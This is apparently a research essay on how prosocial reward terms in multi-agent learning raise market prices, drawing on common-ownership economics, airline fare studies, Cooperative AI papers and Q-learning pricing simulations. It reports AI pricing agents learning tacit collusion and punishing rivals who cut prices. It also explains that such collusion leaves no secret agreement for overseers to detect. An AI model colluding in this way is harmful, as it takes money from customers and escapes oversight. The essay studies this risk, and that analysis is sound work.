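In the running example, two selfish sellers each produce 30 units at a cost of 10 per unit and sell them at 40. If one of them produces 29 units instead, the price rises to 41. That seller's profit falls from 900 to 899, its rival's rises from 900 to 930, and consumer surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,740.50.

A selfish seller won't make this cut, because it would lose 1. A seller with λ at 0.5 also counts half of its rival's gain, so the cut raises its shaped reward by 14. The buyers lose 59.50, almost twice the rival's gain, but neither seller's reward includes that loss.

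A selfish seller ignores both the harm that producing more does to its rival and the larger benefit to buyers. A seller that counted both effects would produce more than 30 units, while one that counts only the harm to its rival produces fewer.

The same reasoning gives the price for any number of sellers n. Let Q be total output and qᵢ the output of seller i. Each unit sold earns 90 − Q, so the shaped reward of seller i is

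Uᵢ = (90 − Q)qᵢ + λ(90 − Q)(Q − qᵢ)

where Q − qᵢ is the rivals' output. Producing one more unit earns the seller 90 − Q. It also lowers the price by 1, which costs the seller qᵢ on its own sales and costs its rivals Q − qᵢ on theirs. The seller counts the rivals' loss at a rate of λ, so its best output is where

90 − Q − qᵢ − λ(Q − qᵢ) = 0

If all sellers produce the same amount q, then Q = nq, and

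q = 90 / (n + 1 + λ(n − 1))

With two sellers, this gives:

| λ | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.25 | 44.6 | 1,917 | 1,534 | 3,451 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 1,984 | 1,322 | 3,306 |
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 | 3,037.50 |

Even moderate concern causes most of the harm. At λ = 0.5, sellers gain 184 of a possible 225, and consumers lose 478 of a possible 787.50. In the ownership example above, the price would be about 40 with one dominant owner and about 49 with 90 small ones.

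Each seller restricts its output because that maximises its own shaped reward. Unlike tacit collusion, this doesn't depend on repeated dealings. The sellers choose their output once, and neither expects a price war if it produces more.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the sellers compete. Suppose two sellers of identical goods set prices instead of quantities. If both charge the same price above cost, each earns half of the total profit and also counts a fraction λ of its rival's half, so sharing the market is worth (1 + λ)/2 of the total to each. A seller that undercuts slightly gets nearly all of the profit, which is worth more whenever λ is below 1. The price therefore stays at cost unless the sellers count each other's profit fully. Real products are rarely identical, and when buyers see some difference between them, prices rise gradually with λ.

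### Social value orientation is the same weight

In the weighted-sum version of social value orientation, the weight on the rivals' mean profit, relative to the seller's own, is tan θ. The mean is the rivals' total divided by n − 1, so the weight on each rival is

λ = tan θ / (n − 1)

Other prosocial rewards correspond to a value of λ too. Giving every agent the group's total or average payoff means λ = 1. In the four-cell prisoner's dilemma, the designer added half of the other agent's payoff to each agent's reward, so λ = 0.5. The table shows how these rewards would affect prices in the running example.

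| Reward | λ, two sellers | Price, two sellers | λ, five sellers | Price, five sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Own profit plus half of each rival's | 0.5 | 48.6 | 0.5 | 43.8 |
| Weighted sum at 45° | 1 | 55 | 0.25 | 35.7 |
| Group total or average | 1 | 55 | 1 | 55 |

At 45°, two sellers charge the monopoly price, while five sellers raise theirs from 25 to only 35.7. The angle sets how much a seller cares about its rivals as a group, so it cares less about each rival as the group grows. Five sellers would need an angle of about 76° to reach the monopoly price.

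In this market, n sellers with weight λ charge the same price as n / (1 + λ(n − 1)) selfish sellers. At 45° the denominator is always 2, so the orientation has the same effect on the price as removing half the sellers. Ten sellers at 45° charge 25, the same price as five selfish sellers.

Negative angles have the opposite effect, so mildly hostile sellers are better for customers than indifferent ones. At −15°, the lowest angle that Madhushani and colleagues used, two sellers have a λ of about −0.27 and charge 34.

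McKee and colleagues' version can't be converted to a single λ because its penalty depends on how the profit is divided, not on how large it is. Penalties for inequality, such as envy and guilt, can raise or lower prices.

### A seller that cares alone loses money

In a stag hunt, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a selfish owner could gain by making only its own agent prosocial. In the running example, an owner who did this would earn less. If one seller has λ = 0.5 and the other is selfish, the caring seller cuts its output to 18, the selfish one expands to 36, and the price is 46. The caring seller earns 648, instead of the 900 it would earn if both were selfish, and its rival earns 1,296.

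Pairs can have the same problem. Three selfish sellers each produce 22.5 units and earn 506.25, at a price of 32.50. If two of them start to maximise their joint profit without counting the third's, they produce 30 units together, and the third seller also produces 30. The price rises to 40, but each member of the pair earns only 450, while the third seller earns 900. Consumer surplus falls by 478. The third seller and the consumers are both outsiders here, but the seller gains as the pair's competitor, while the consumers lose as its customers.

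Competing owners therefore have little reason to set λ above zero independently. Someone who benefits from every seller's profits, such as a shareholder in all of them, would have a reason. A company that supplies pricing software to the whole market might too, if its fees rose with its clients' combined profit.

### When concern lowers prices

López and Vives study a case in which a higher λ can help buyers. Sellers also spend money on research that lowers their costs, and some of the benefit leaks to rivals. A selfish seller ignores the benefit to rivals and does too little research. With a higher λ, it takes their savings into account, so it may do more research, and the lower costs can lead it to produce more. But a higher λ also gives it a reason to hold output back, so whether buyers gain depends on how much of the benefit leaks.

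López and Vives measure the leak, or spillover, by how much a unit of a rival's research reduces a seller's costs, compared with a unit of the seller's own. With demand like that in the running example, a higher λ increases research if this figure is above 1/(n + 1), which is one third for two sellers. The estimates they cite for US companies average 0.4 to 0.5 but vary widely between industries. Buyers benefit only if output rises too, which requires larger spillovers. López and Vives therefore find that overlapping ownership is beneficial in far fewer cases when judged by consumer surplus alone than when judged by consumer surplus and profit together.

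The other exception comes from counting more companies. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, model an economy in which shareholders own companies in many industries. When one industry produces more, its goods become cheaper relative to everything else, so companies in other industries gain. A manager who counts those companies' profits has a reason to expand output. In their model, with many industries and two equal sellers in each, the markup over cost as a share of the price is

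(1/3) × (1/2 + λ_within/2 − λ_outside)

if the measure of how readily buyers switch between industries is 3, the value they use in their simulations. Selfish sellers have a markup of 17%. If they count each other fully and nobody else, it doubles to 33%. If they also count every company in other industries fully, it falls to zero.

No one in this model gives direct weight to the buyers' welfare. Buyers benefit because the other companies also gain from low prices. An investor that owns every company can therefore have the opposite effect on prices from one that owns only a few competitors.

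### Do airlines with the same owners charge more?

*Free entry* (2024) tracks the average λ that ownership implies among the 1,500 largest companies in the United States, and finds that overlapping ownership has grown over nearly 40 years. Fox and Patel (2022) report in *Common Ownership* that the three largest fund managers together hold about 21% of a typical S&P 500 company. If company managers act on the λ that ownership implies, prices should be higher where competitors share more owners.

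*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) tested this with airline tickets. Airlines suit the question because each route is a separate market, and two airlines may compete on one route but not on another. Airlines also share many owners. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held about half of the company, and all seven were among Southwest's ten largest.

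Azar and colleagues used a 10% sample of US tickets from 2001 to 2014, which gave them over a million observations, each covering one airline on one route in one quarter. For every route they calculated a standard concentration index, which is the sum of the airlines' squared market shares. They then calculated how much common ownership adds to the index by multiplying the market shares of each pair of airlines by the λ implied by their shareholders. By 2014 the addition averaged about 2,500 points on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. US authorities at the time presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

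They then compared fares over time for the same airline on the same route, controlling for ordinary concentration, fuel costs and the presence of low-cost rivals. Fares were about 3–7% higher on the average route than they would have been with separate owners. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which makes it unlikely that fares were higher because investors had bought into routes where demand was growing.

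A second test used the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. Combining their portfolios increased common ownership on some routes more than on others. Airlines were a tiny part of both portfolios, so expected fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. Azar and colleagues used the variation across routes to estimate that common ownership raised fares by 10–12%, and that the takeover alone raised them by about half a percent.

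Five sellers at 45° in the running example would add 2,000 points to the same index. Azar and colleagues associate an increase of that size with fares about 4% higher, while the formula gives prices 43% higher. The example isn't calibrated to airlines, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, but the data don't show airlines pricing as a cartel would.

### The dispute over the airline result

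*Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi, 2022) argues that the correlation is probably spurious. The index combines ownership with market shares, which both affect fares and respond to them. For example, an airline that raises its fares may lose passengers to its rivals.

To separate the two parts, they calculated the index twice. It still had a strong positive correlation with fares when they used real market shares and made-up ownership, but the correlation disappeared when they used real ownership and made-up market shares. They concluded that market shares drive the result.

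Dennis and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured control. It assumed that shareholders exert control by voting, but shareholders can also threaten to sell. When the researchers allowed for such alternatives, the link to fares became statistically insignificant. The original study also assumed that shareholders kept full control of airlines under bankruptcy protection, which included at least one major airline in half of the quarters studied. Without that assumption, the link became much weaker.

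Azar, Schmalz and Tecu defend their result in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*. They show that the version with made-up ownership is strongly and negatively correlated with market shares, rather than holding them fixed as Dennis and colleagues claim. The correlation arises mechanically because the airlines in the data vary across routes and quarters. The original study also contains evidence against the criticism. Fares followed ownership by the largest and long-term shareholders, but not ownership by shareholders too small or short-term to have much control, although both calculations use the same market shares. The results were also similar when quarters with a major bankruptcy were excluded.

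Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson used a different method to study breakfast cereals. They estimated demand and then compared how well different assumptions about the producers' objectives explained the prices. The assumption that producers maximise their own profit fitted better than the assumption that they also count their rivals' profits in the way common ownership implies.

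In the newest airline results, Azar and Vives separate shareholders' stakes in competing airlines from their stakes in other industries. They measure the average λ instead of the index their critics attacked, and use mergers between financial institutions as a further source of variation. As their theory predicts, fares rise when an airline's shareholders own more of its competitors and fall when they own more of other industries. The net effect is higher fares on some routes and lower fares on others. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three fund managers at the centre of the debate, is associated with lower fares overall, though the association isn't statistically significant in every test. José Azar also co-wrote the original study that started the dispute, and these results substantially revise its findings.

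Ederer and Pellegrino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, find another reason to expect uneven effects. In their model of US public companies, the effect of common ownership depends on how much companies with the same owners compete with each other. If a fund owns an airline and a cereal maker, neither company has a reason to raise its prices to help the other, because they don't compete.

### A manager may ignore λ, but an agent is trained on it

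This evidence doesn't refute the result that sellers restrict output if they maximise their own profit plus λ times their rivals' and nothing else in the market changes. The dispute is mostly about whether managers maximise that sum. A fund may want higher profits across an industry, but the person setting fares on one route has never met the fund's staff and may earn a bonus for beating the competition.

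Azar and colleagues suggest that the funds may not need to instruct managers. If the largest shareholders never push for tougher competition, managers may settle for a quiet life with high margins. Pay may also matter, since López and Vives cite evidence that companies in industries with more common ownership rely less on pay based on managers' performance relative to rivals. Fox and Patel, whose article is about whether managers really compete less, describe the whole question as a source of "acute disagreement".

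The designer of a learning agent with a prosocial reward writes λ into the reward, directly or as an angle, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise that reward. This doesn't require the chain from shareholders to managers, so the main doubt about common ownership applies much less to such agents.

Trained agents can still fall short of what the reward implies, as McKee and colleagues' agents did. The calculation also assumes that selfish sellers would charge 40, but selfish pricing algorithms may already charge more.

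Another obstacle is that calculating the reward requires the rivals' profits, which competing companies don't normally share. One company that owned or supplied all the agents could have that information. It could also give every agent the same λ, which avoids the losses that a single caring seller suffers. A prosocial reward is therefore most likely to raise prices where one designer controls several sellers' agents.

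### Unwanted cooperation in AI research

Allan Dafoe and colleagues discuss this kind of harm in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which sets out a research programme for building agents that cooperate better and includes a section on how this could go wrong. By definition, better cooperation helps the agents that cooperate, but it may hurt those they exclude. The paper's examples include criminals who use reputation systems to trade with each other and bidders who collude in an auction.

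They treat the loss of useful competition as a related danger. Competition rewards effort, reveals private information and helps direct resources to where they are most useful. Societies therefore forbid some forms of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or companies coordinating prices.

Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widespread improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm. They argue that such an improvement directly benefits those who cooperate, while the harm to others is secondary and will often be smaller if the improvement is spread widely. They add that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both biological and human history. They present this as a hypothesis and say the strength of the first argument depends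 on the setting.

The hypothesis fails for the two sellers. When they move from the selfish outcome to the joint-profit outcome, the secondary harm to consumers is three and a half times the direct benefit to the sellers. The hypothesis could still hold for abilities that buyers acquire too, since buyers who could bargain as a group might win back some of the loss. But a prosocial reward that covers only the sellers doesn't give buyers any bargaining power.

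Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* listed collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI systems can fail, alongside conflict and failure to coordinate. Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often against a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They do so because it may be hard to say that a simple algorithm intends to collude, existing law may not cover what it does, and the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold when agents communicate in ways unlike ours.

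The broader definition covers sellers with a positive λ. They don't need to exchange messages, threaten each other or hide anything, so someone looking for a secret agreement would find none. The evidence would be the reward function and an output lower than selfish sellers would choose.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss inequity aversion, but as a possible remedy for conflict, and list it among the "cooperative dispositions" that have improved results in social dilemmas. Under their definitions, the same reward term can remedy conflict in one setting and cause collusion in another, depending on whether people want the agents to cooperate. For example, setting λ = 1 for five agents in Harvest would be a success if they left enough apples to grow back, but setting it for five sellers would raise the price from 25 to 55.

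## The case that the direction of harm depends on the game

Two sellers that push up a price and two agents that clean a river can have the same prosocial reward. The reward encourages each agent to help the other insiders, but the game determines which actions help them and how those actions affect everyone else. On this view, the reward's effects in Cleanup are a poor guide to its effects in a market, and vice versa.

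### A test for the direction

A prosocial term harms outsiders only when the action that helps fellow insiders hurts the people outside.

The test is whether a small change in one agent's behaviour affects the other insiders and the outsiders in the same direction. If it does, concern among insiders also benefits the outsiders, but if one group gains and the other loses, that concern harms the outsiders. In the running example, a seller that cuts its output helps its rival and hurts buyers, so concern between the sellers harms buyers.

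| Insiders | Action that helps the other insiders | Outsiders | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Producing less | Customers | Harm, through higher prices |
| Agents in Cleanup | Cleaning the river | People who use the water downstream | Benefit, through cleaner water |
| Agents in Harvest | Leaving apples so that more grow | People who use the orchard later | Benefit, because the orchard survives |

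Only the first row is based on a calculation. The other two are inferences, because the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by McKee and colleagues included no outsiders.

The reasoning also depends on details the games leave out. People downstream benefit if cleaning removes the waste, but not if it only washes the waste towards them. If the agents in Harvest sold their apples, holding back would mean selling fewer at first and more later, so early buyers would lose and later ones would gain.

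Markets fail the test because a seller takes profit from its rival by offering buyers a better deal, so the rival's loss comes with a gain for buyers. This reason doesn't apply to the river or the orchard. An agent that strips an orchard hurts the others by destroying something, which benefits no outsiders.

A single action can also help some outsiders and harm others. Suppose each unit the two sellers make also causes smoke that costs their neighbours 60. When the sellers move from the selfish outcome to the one that maximizes their joint profit, they make 15 fewer units. Consumers lose 787.50, as before, but the neighbours gain 900. The test therefore has to cover each group of outsiders separately, and someone has to decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

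The test also assumes that the term rewards agents for raising each other's payoffs. Shared reward and the weighted-sum version of social value orientation do this. Penalties for inequality may not, because an agent can reduce a gap by helping the agent behind it or by hurting the one ahead.

### Guilt supports high prices, envy supports low ones

İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, analyze quantity-setting sellers with the envy and guilt penalties that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. When two sellers have the same costs and produce the same amount, they earn the same, and both penalties are zero. If one seller then produces more, it also earns more than its rival, because both get the same margin on each unit, so it incurs the guilt penalty. If it produces less, it earns less and incurs the envy penalty. The penalties therefore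 discourage each seller from moving away from equal output, even at output levels that selfish sellers would abandon.

Suppose the weights on envy (α) and guilt (β) are both 0.5, and each seller produces 22.5 units, half the output that maximises their joint profit. A seller that adds one unit earns 21.50 more but ends up 44 ahead of its rival. The guilt penalty is 22, which exceeds the gain, so the seller keeps its output at 22.5. Now suppose each produces 33.75 units, more than the 30 each would produce if both were selfish. A seller that cuts one unit earns 10.25 more but falls 23.50 behind its rival. The envy penalty is 11.75, so the seller again keeps its output unchanged.

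The limits follow from the formula for the weight on rivals (λ). A seller that is ahead maximises (1 − β) × its own profit + β × its rival's, which is the same as having a λ of β/(1 − β). A seller that is behind maximises (1 + α) × its own profit − α × its rival's, so its λ is −α/(1 + α). In the running example, this means that any equal output from

90(1 − β)/(3 − 2β) to 90(1 + α)/(3 + 2α)

is an equilibrium, where neither seller gains by changing its output alone.

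| Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Highest stable price | Lowest stable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 55 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 40 | 32.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 32.50 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 41.0 | 16.9 |

With both weights at 0.5, the same reward can lead to consumer surplus as low as 1,012.50 or as high as 2,278, compared with 1,800 when the sellers are selfish. *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition* (Santos-Pinto, 2007) therefore finds it unclear whether this kind of inequity aversion is good or bad for consumers in general. More guilt allows higher prices and more envy allows lower ones, but the theory doesn't predict where in the range the sellers will settle.

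The last row uses the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Nearly all of its price range is below the selfish price, so sellers with these weights would probably be good for customers. But the comparison is rough, because Hughes and colleagues applied the weights to payoffs built up over many steps, which would widen the range at both ends.

Very strong guilt can hurt everyone. At β = 0.75, two sellers can get stuck at 15 units each and a price of 70. Each then earns 900, the same as if both were selfish and charged 40.

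### One selfish seller, or unequal costs

The range exists only if every seller has these terms. The seller with the least guilt sets the upper limit on the price, because it is the first to expand when output is low. The seller with the least envy sets the lower limit. If one of the two sellers is selfish, the only equilibrium is the selfish one, at a price of 40. Customers do better than they would if the selfish seller were paired with one whose λ is 0.5, when the price would be 46. The seller with the guilt term doesn't keep its output low when its rival expands, because it would no longer be ahead.

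İriş and Santos-Pinto use this to explain why, in laboratory markets, pairs of sellers sometimes collude, while groups of four or more usually end up near the selfish outcome or compete harder. If people's weights vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include someone with almost no guilt and someone with almost no envy, so the range of possible prices shrinks. But a designer who gives every agent the same weights removes this protection. Five sellers with both weights at 0.5 can settle on any price from 20.6 to 35.7, while five selfish sellers charge 25.

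The laboratory evidence fits the theory loosely. *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* (Santos-Pinto, 2007) draws on an experiment by Steffen Huck and colleagues in which paired sellers each chose how much to produce and whether to move early or late. Selfish sellers would have produced 8 units each, and 6 each would have maximised joint profit. In the version with the most choices, pairs colluded successfully in 25 of 445 cases and reached the selfish outcome in 64. Average output was slightly above 8, which suggests envy more than guilt.

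In the most telling result, sellers who moved second produced more on average as the first seller's output rose within the range of 7 to 12 units. People who dislike inequality would respond this way, whereas selfish sellers would produce less. Still, 42% of the outcomes fitted none of the patterns that the researchers had named, and the theory that people dislike inequality is hard to refute because it allows a whole range of outcomes.

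If the sellers' costs differ, guilt and envy can operate at the same time. Suppose one seller's cost is 10 per unit and the other's is 25. Selfish sellers would produce 35 and 20 units, at a price of 45. If the lower-cost seller has β = 0.2 and the higher-cost seller has α = 0.25, guilt leads the lower-cost seller to cut its output to 28.75, and envy leads the higher-cost seller to expand to 26. The price rises only to 45.25. The sellers bear most of the loss. Their joint profit falls from 1,625 to about 1,540 as production moves to the higher-cost seller.

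The effect also depends on how sellers compete. Suppose two sellers of identical goods set prices. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit but is penalized β times its lead, which equals that profit. Undercutting is therefore worth 1 − β of the total, while sharing the market is worth half. Santos-Pinto shows that the price stays at cost unless every seller's β is at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of sellers. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. If every seller meets it, any price up to the most that buyers would pay is possible.

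### An equal cartel and equal competition have the same angle

In McKee and colleagues' version of social value orientation, the penalty depends on how the payoffs are divided, not on how large they are. The angle is 45° whether both sellers earn 1,012.50 as a cartel, 900 by competing selfishly, or 10 by competing much harder. A seller with a target of 45° has no penalty in any of these cases.

Each seller's reward also includes its own profit, so both would prefer the cartel. But neither can reach it alone, and moving away from an equal split in either direction brings a penalty. As with envy and guilt, this makes a range of prices stable. In the running example, a penalty of about 18 per degree is just enough to hold two sellers at the joint-profit price of 55, but it would also hold them at any price down to about 30.

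In the weighted sum, by contrast, 45° gives two sellers a λ of 1 and a single equilibrium price of 55. Two designers could therefore both report training "prosocial" sellers at 45°, while one designer's sellers charge almost twice as much as the other's.

The price customers face may then depend on how the designer tunes the reward. McKee and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest collective return. In a market, collective return is joint profit, so the same procedure would favour the setting that produced behaviour closest to a cartel's.

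### Sellers that try to beat each other

If concern between sellers hurts customers, hostility should help them. The extreme case is a seller that maximises the difference between its own profit and its rivals' average. With n sellers, λ is then −1/(n − 1). The formula for output gives each seller 90/n units, so total output is 90 and the price equals the cost of 10, however many sellers there are.

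If both sellers start at the selfish outcome of 30 units each and one expands to 31, it loses 1 in profit, but its rival loses 30. The seller that expanded is now 29 ahead, so a seller that only wants to win would expand. Such sellers keep expanding as long as the price is above cost, because whoever sells more earns more. At 45 units each, the price equals cost, and a seller that made one more unit would fall behind.

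Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that competition for survival can produce this behaviour. If sellers survive by earning more than their rivals, one that gives up a little profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more can outlast one that maximises profit. In Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, sellers reach the competitive price without maximising anything, by copying whichever output earned the most in the last round and occasionally experimenting. When the price is above cost, the largest producer earns the most and the others copy it. When the price is below cost, the largest producer loses the most, so sellers copy a smaller one. A training method that repeatedly copied the highest-earning agent in a market might push prices down in the same way.

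Compared with selfish sellers, these rivals leave consumers 2,250 better off and give up their entire joint profit of 1,800. Sellers with fixed costs couldn't do this for long.

Whether hostility between agents harms other people also depends on the game. An agent in Cleanup that is rewarded only for finishing ahead of the others has no reason to clean, since cleaning gives the others apples. Such agents would leave people who depend on the river worse off, but customers would be better off buying from them.

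### Repeated play: how much patience collusion takes

The calculations so far cover a single round. When sellers meet repeatedly, they can also collude tacitly. The usual measure of how easily they can do so is a patience threshold, which is the lowest value a seller can place on a unit of reward next period, relative to a unit today, and still prefer to cooperate. A lower threshold makes collusion possible for more sellers, but doesn't mean they will collude.

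Suppose the two sellers in the running example each produce 22.5 units, and if either one cheats, both return permanently to one-shot play. A seller that cheats gains once and then loses in every later period. The threshold equals the one-time gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period. All amounts below are in shaped reward, which includes λ times the rival's profit.

| λ | One-shot price | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later period | Patience threshold |
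|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 126.6 | 112.5 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 44.6 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 0.514 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.501 |

The general formula is (3 + λ)²/(λ² + 14λ + 17), which falls only from 9/17 to 1/2 as λ goes from 0 towards 1. Concern makes cheating less attractive because cheating hurts the rival, but it also makes the punishment milder, because sellers that care about each other restrict their output in one-shot play as well. These two effects almost cancel, so concern here harms customers mainly by raising the one-shot price and barely changes how easily the sellers can collude.

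The reverse is true if the sellers set prices for identical goods. The one-shot price stays at cost for any λ below 1, so concern doesn't soften the punishment. A seller that undercuts gets the whole profit once instead of (1 + λ)/2 of it in every period, so the threshold is (1 − λ)/2. This is one half for selfish sellers and one quarter at λ = 0.5. Testing these sellers in a single round would show no harm to consumers. In repeated play, concern could help the sellers reach a price of 55 instead of 10, which would cost consumers 3,037.50.

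The threshold may matter less for learning agents than it appears to from the table, because designers often set the discount factor at 0.9 or higher, far above any threshold listed. Agents that patient can sustain collusion with or without concern, so the outcome depends on whether they learn to collude during training.

### Evidence from sellers that own parts of each other

Economists have studied the price-setting case in companies that own shares in their rivals but have no say in how the rivals are run. If each of two companies receives a quarter of the other's profit, both behave as if λ were 0.25. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) extends this to any number of companies and any pattern of holdings. It proves that when one company increases its stake in a rival, tacit collusion never becomes harder.

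When a company buys more shares in a rival, collusion becomes easier if every company has a stake in at least one rival, the company most tempted to cheat has a direct or indirect stake in the buyer, and the rival whose shares are bought isn't one of those most tempted. If any of these conditions fails, the extra stake makes no difference. Collusion breaks down as soon as one member cheats, so the most tempted member determines whether it holds. For example, if two of three sellers care about each other and the third is selfish, the third still has a threshold of two thirds.

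Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev (2012) allow the companies' costs to differ. They again find that increases in mutual stakes never hinder collusion, and that a stake held by the lowest-cost company can raise the collusive price.

Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) tested price-setting with identical goods in a laboratory, giving participants equal stakes in each other. When the same people played each other repeatedly, those with stakes colluded more than those without, as the theory predicts. Average prices also rose with the size of the stakes when people played each partner only once, although in theory the price should then stay at cost. Benndorf and Odenkirchen explain this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Stakes in a rival reduce the reward for undercutting, so people undercut less reliably. Learning agents also make mistakes, especially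 while they explore, so even slight concern between price-setters could raise prices in a single round.

### When concern weakens the threat

Concern can also make cooperation harder to sustain. In 1988 Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out that people who care about each other can't credibly threaten severe punishments. If both sides know they will still treat each other fairly well after a betrayal, each has less to lose by betraying the other. In 1992 David Malueg applied the same idea to companies that own stakes in each other and compete by choosing how much to produce. He found that the stakes could make collusion easier or harder, depending on demand.

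Prosocial rewards make collusion harder to sustain in the following market. Production is free, nobody will pay more than 100, and each extra unit lowers the price by the same percentage. The price that maximizes joint profit is 36.8. In one-shot play, selfish sellers charge 13.5 and sellers with λ = 0.5 charge 26.4. The patience threshold for collusion rises from 0.446 for selfish sellers to 0.463 at λ = 0.5, because the effect of milder punishment outweighs the effect of a weaker temptation to cheat.

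This could help customers, but only if the sellers' patience is between those two figures. In that range, selfish sellers could use this punishment to hold the price at 36.8, but caring sellers couldn't. Less patient sellers can't sustain the joint-profit price whether they are selfish or caring, and concern still nearly doubles what they charge in one-shot play. More patient sellers can sustain it in both cases. The result is therefore a weak reason to expect prosocial sellers to be good for their customers.

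Gilo and colleagues doubt that weaker punishment matters much in practice, because companies would have no reason to buy stakes in rivals if doing so made collusion harder. That argument doesn't apply to a designer who adds a prosocial term for some other reason and never checks how the term affects profits.

The threat of punishment stays strong if sellers stop caring about each other after a betrayal. *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity* (İriş and Santos-Pinto, 2013) models sellers that care about rivals who treat them kindly and are indifferent or hostile to those who don't. If these sellers see the collusive price as kind and the punishment price as unkind, they can collude more easily than selfish sellers. Otherwise, collusion can be easier or harder. In the running example, if λ is 0.5 while both quantity-setters cooperate and drops to 0 once the punishment starts, the patience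 threshold falls from 0.53 to about 0.05, partly because a cheating seller also loses the reward it was getting from its rival's profit.

Inequity aversion is partly conditional in this way, because a seller puts positive weight on a rival's profit when it is ahead and negative weight when it is behind. Two quantity-setters with guilt of β = 0.25 can support a price of at most 46 in a single round, so they need the threat of punishment to reach 55. Without envy, the worst stable punishment is the selfish price of 40, and the patience threshold for sustaining 55 is 0.27. Adding envy of α = 0.5 makes a price of 32.50 stable, and using that price as the punishment lowers the threshold to 0.14. Envy allows lower prices in a single round, but in repeated play the threat of those prices makes a high price easier to sustain.

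## Do self-interested agents overcharge outsiders anyway?

If selfish agents learn to charge high prices on their own, a prosocial reward adds little harm for customers, and removing it would do little to protect them. The theory of repeated dealings doesn't settle whether selfish agents will learn this, so the evidence comes from simulated markets in which each seller pursues only its own profit. Early simulations used simple learning algorithms, and more recent ones use language models.

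### High prices from trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built the market that many later experiments copy. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 per unit to supply, and they repeatedly set prices simultaneously. Selfish sellers who competed for only one round would charge 1.47, while the price that maximises joint profit is 1.93.

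The sellers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds the profit a seller expects from now on if it picks a certain price in a certain situation, and the situation is the prices both sellers charged recently. After each period the seller updates one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here, s is the situation, a is the price, δ is the discount factor and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.15, the estimate moves 15% of the way from its old value towards what the seller just experienced. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one.

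Researchers measure the outcome by *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in a single selfish round and 100% if they earn the maximum joint profit. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment, each lasting until the sellers' behaviour settled, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. Prices ended somewhat below the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of Q-learning sellers, gives the profit gain as 85%. Three or four sellers also kept prices well above the competitive level, though the effect weakened as their number grew.

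The table applies the formulas for this market to show what such a gain means for buyers. It assumes that there are 100 potential buyers per period and that both Q-learners charge the same constant price.

| Sellers | Price | Joint profit | Profit gain | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, single round | 1.47 | 44.6 | 0% | 71.5 |
| λ = 0.5, single round | 1.71 | 61.4 | 73% | 49.9 |
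| Selfish Q-learners | 1.77 | 64.1 | 85% | 45.2 |
| Maximum joint profit | 1.93 | 67.5 | 100% | 32.7 |

The selfish Q-learners charge as much as sellers with a weight on rivals (λ) of about 0.61 would in a single round. Even without a prosocial term, consumers lose 26.3 relative to competition, compared with 38.8 under monopoly.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if the threat of punishment sustains them. To test for this, they forced one seller to undercut the other for one period after both had settled. The other seller lowered its price, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish defection.

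They argue that this matters in practice. A firm would soon drop an algorithm that kept its price high by mistake, but it has no reason to drop one that keeps its price high because rivals would punish a cut.

### Threats or mistaken estimates

An older experiment gives some reason for doubt. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak trained Q-learners to choose quantities, as in the running example, and the sellers produced less than selfish sellers should. Output was even lower when the sellers ignored future profit and had no memory of past actions. These sellers couldn't punish a rival, because they didn't remember what it had done, and the prospect of punishment wouldn't have deterred them.

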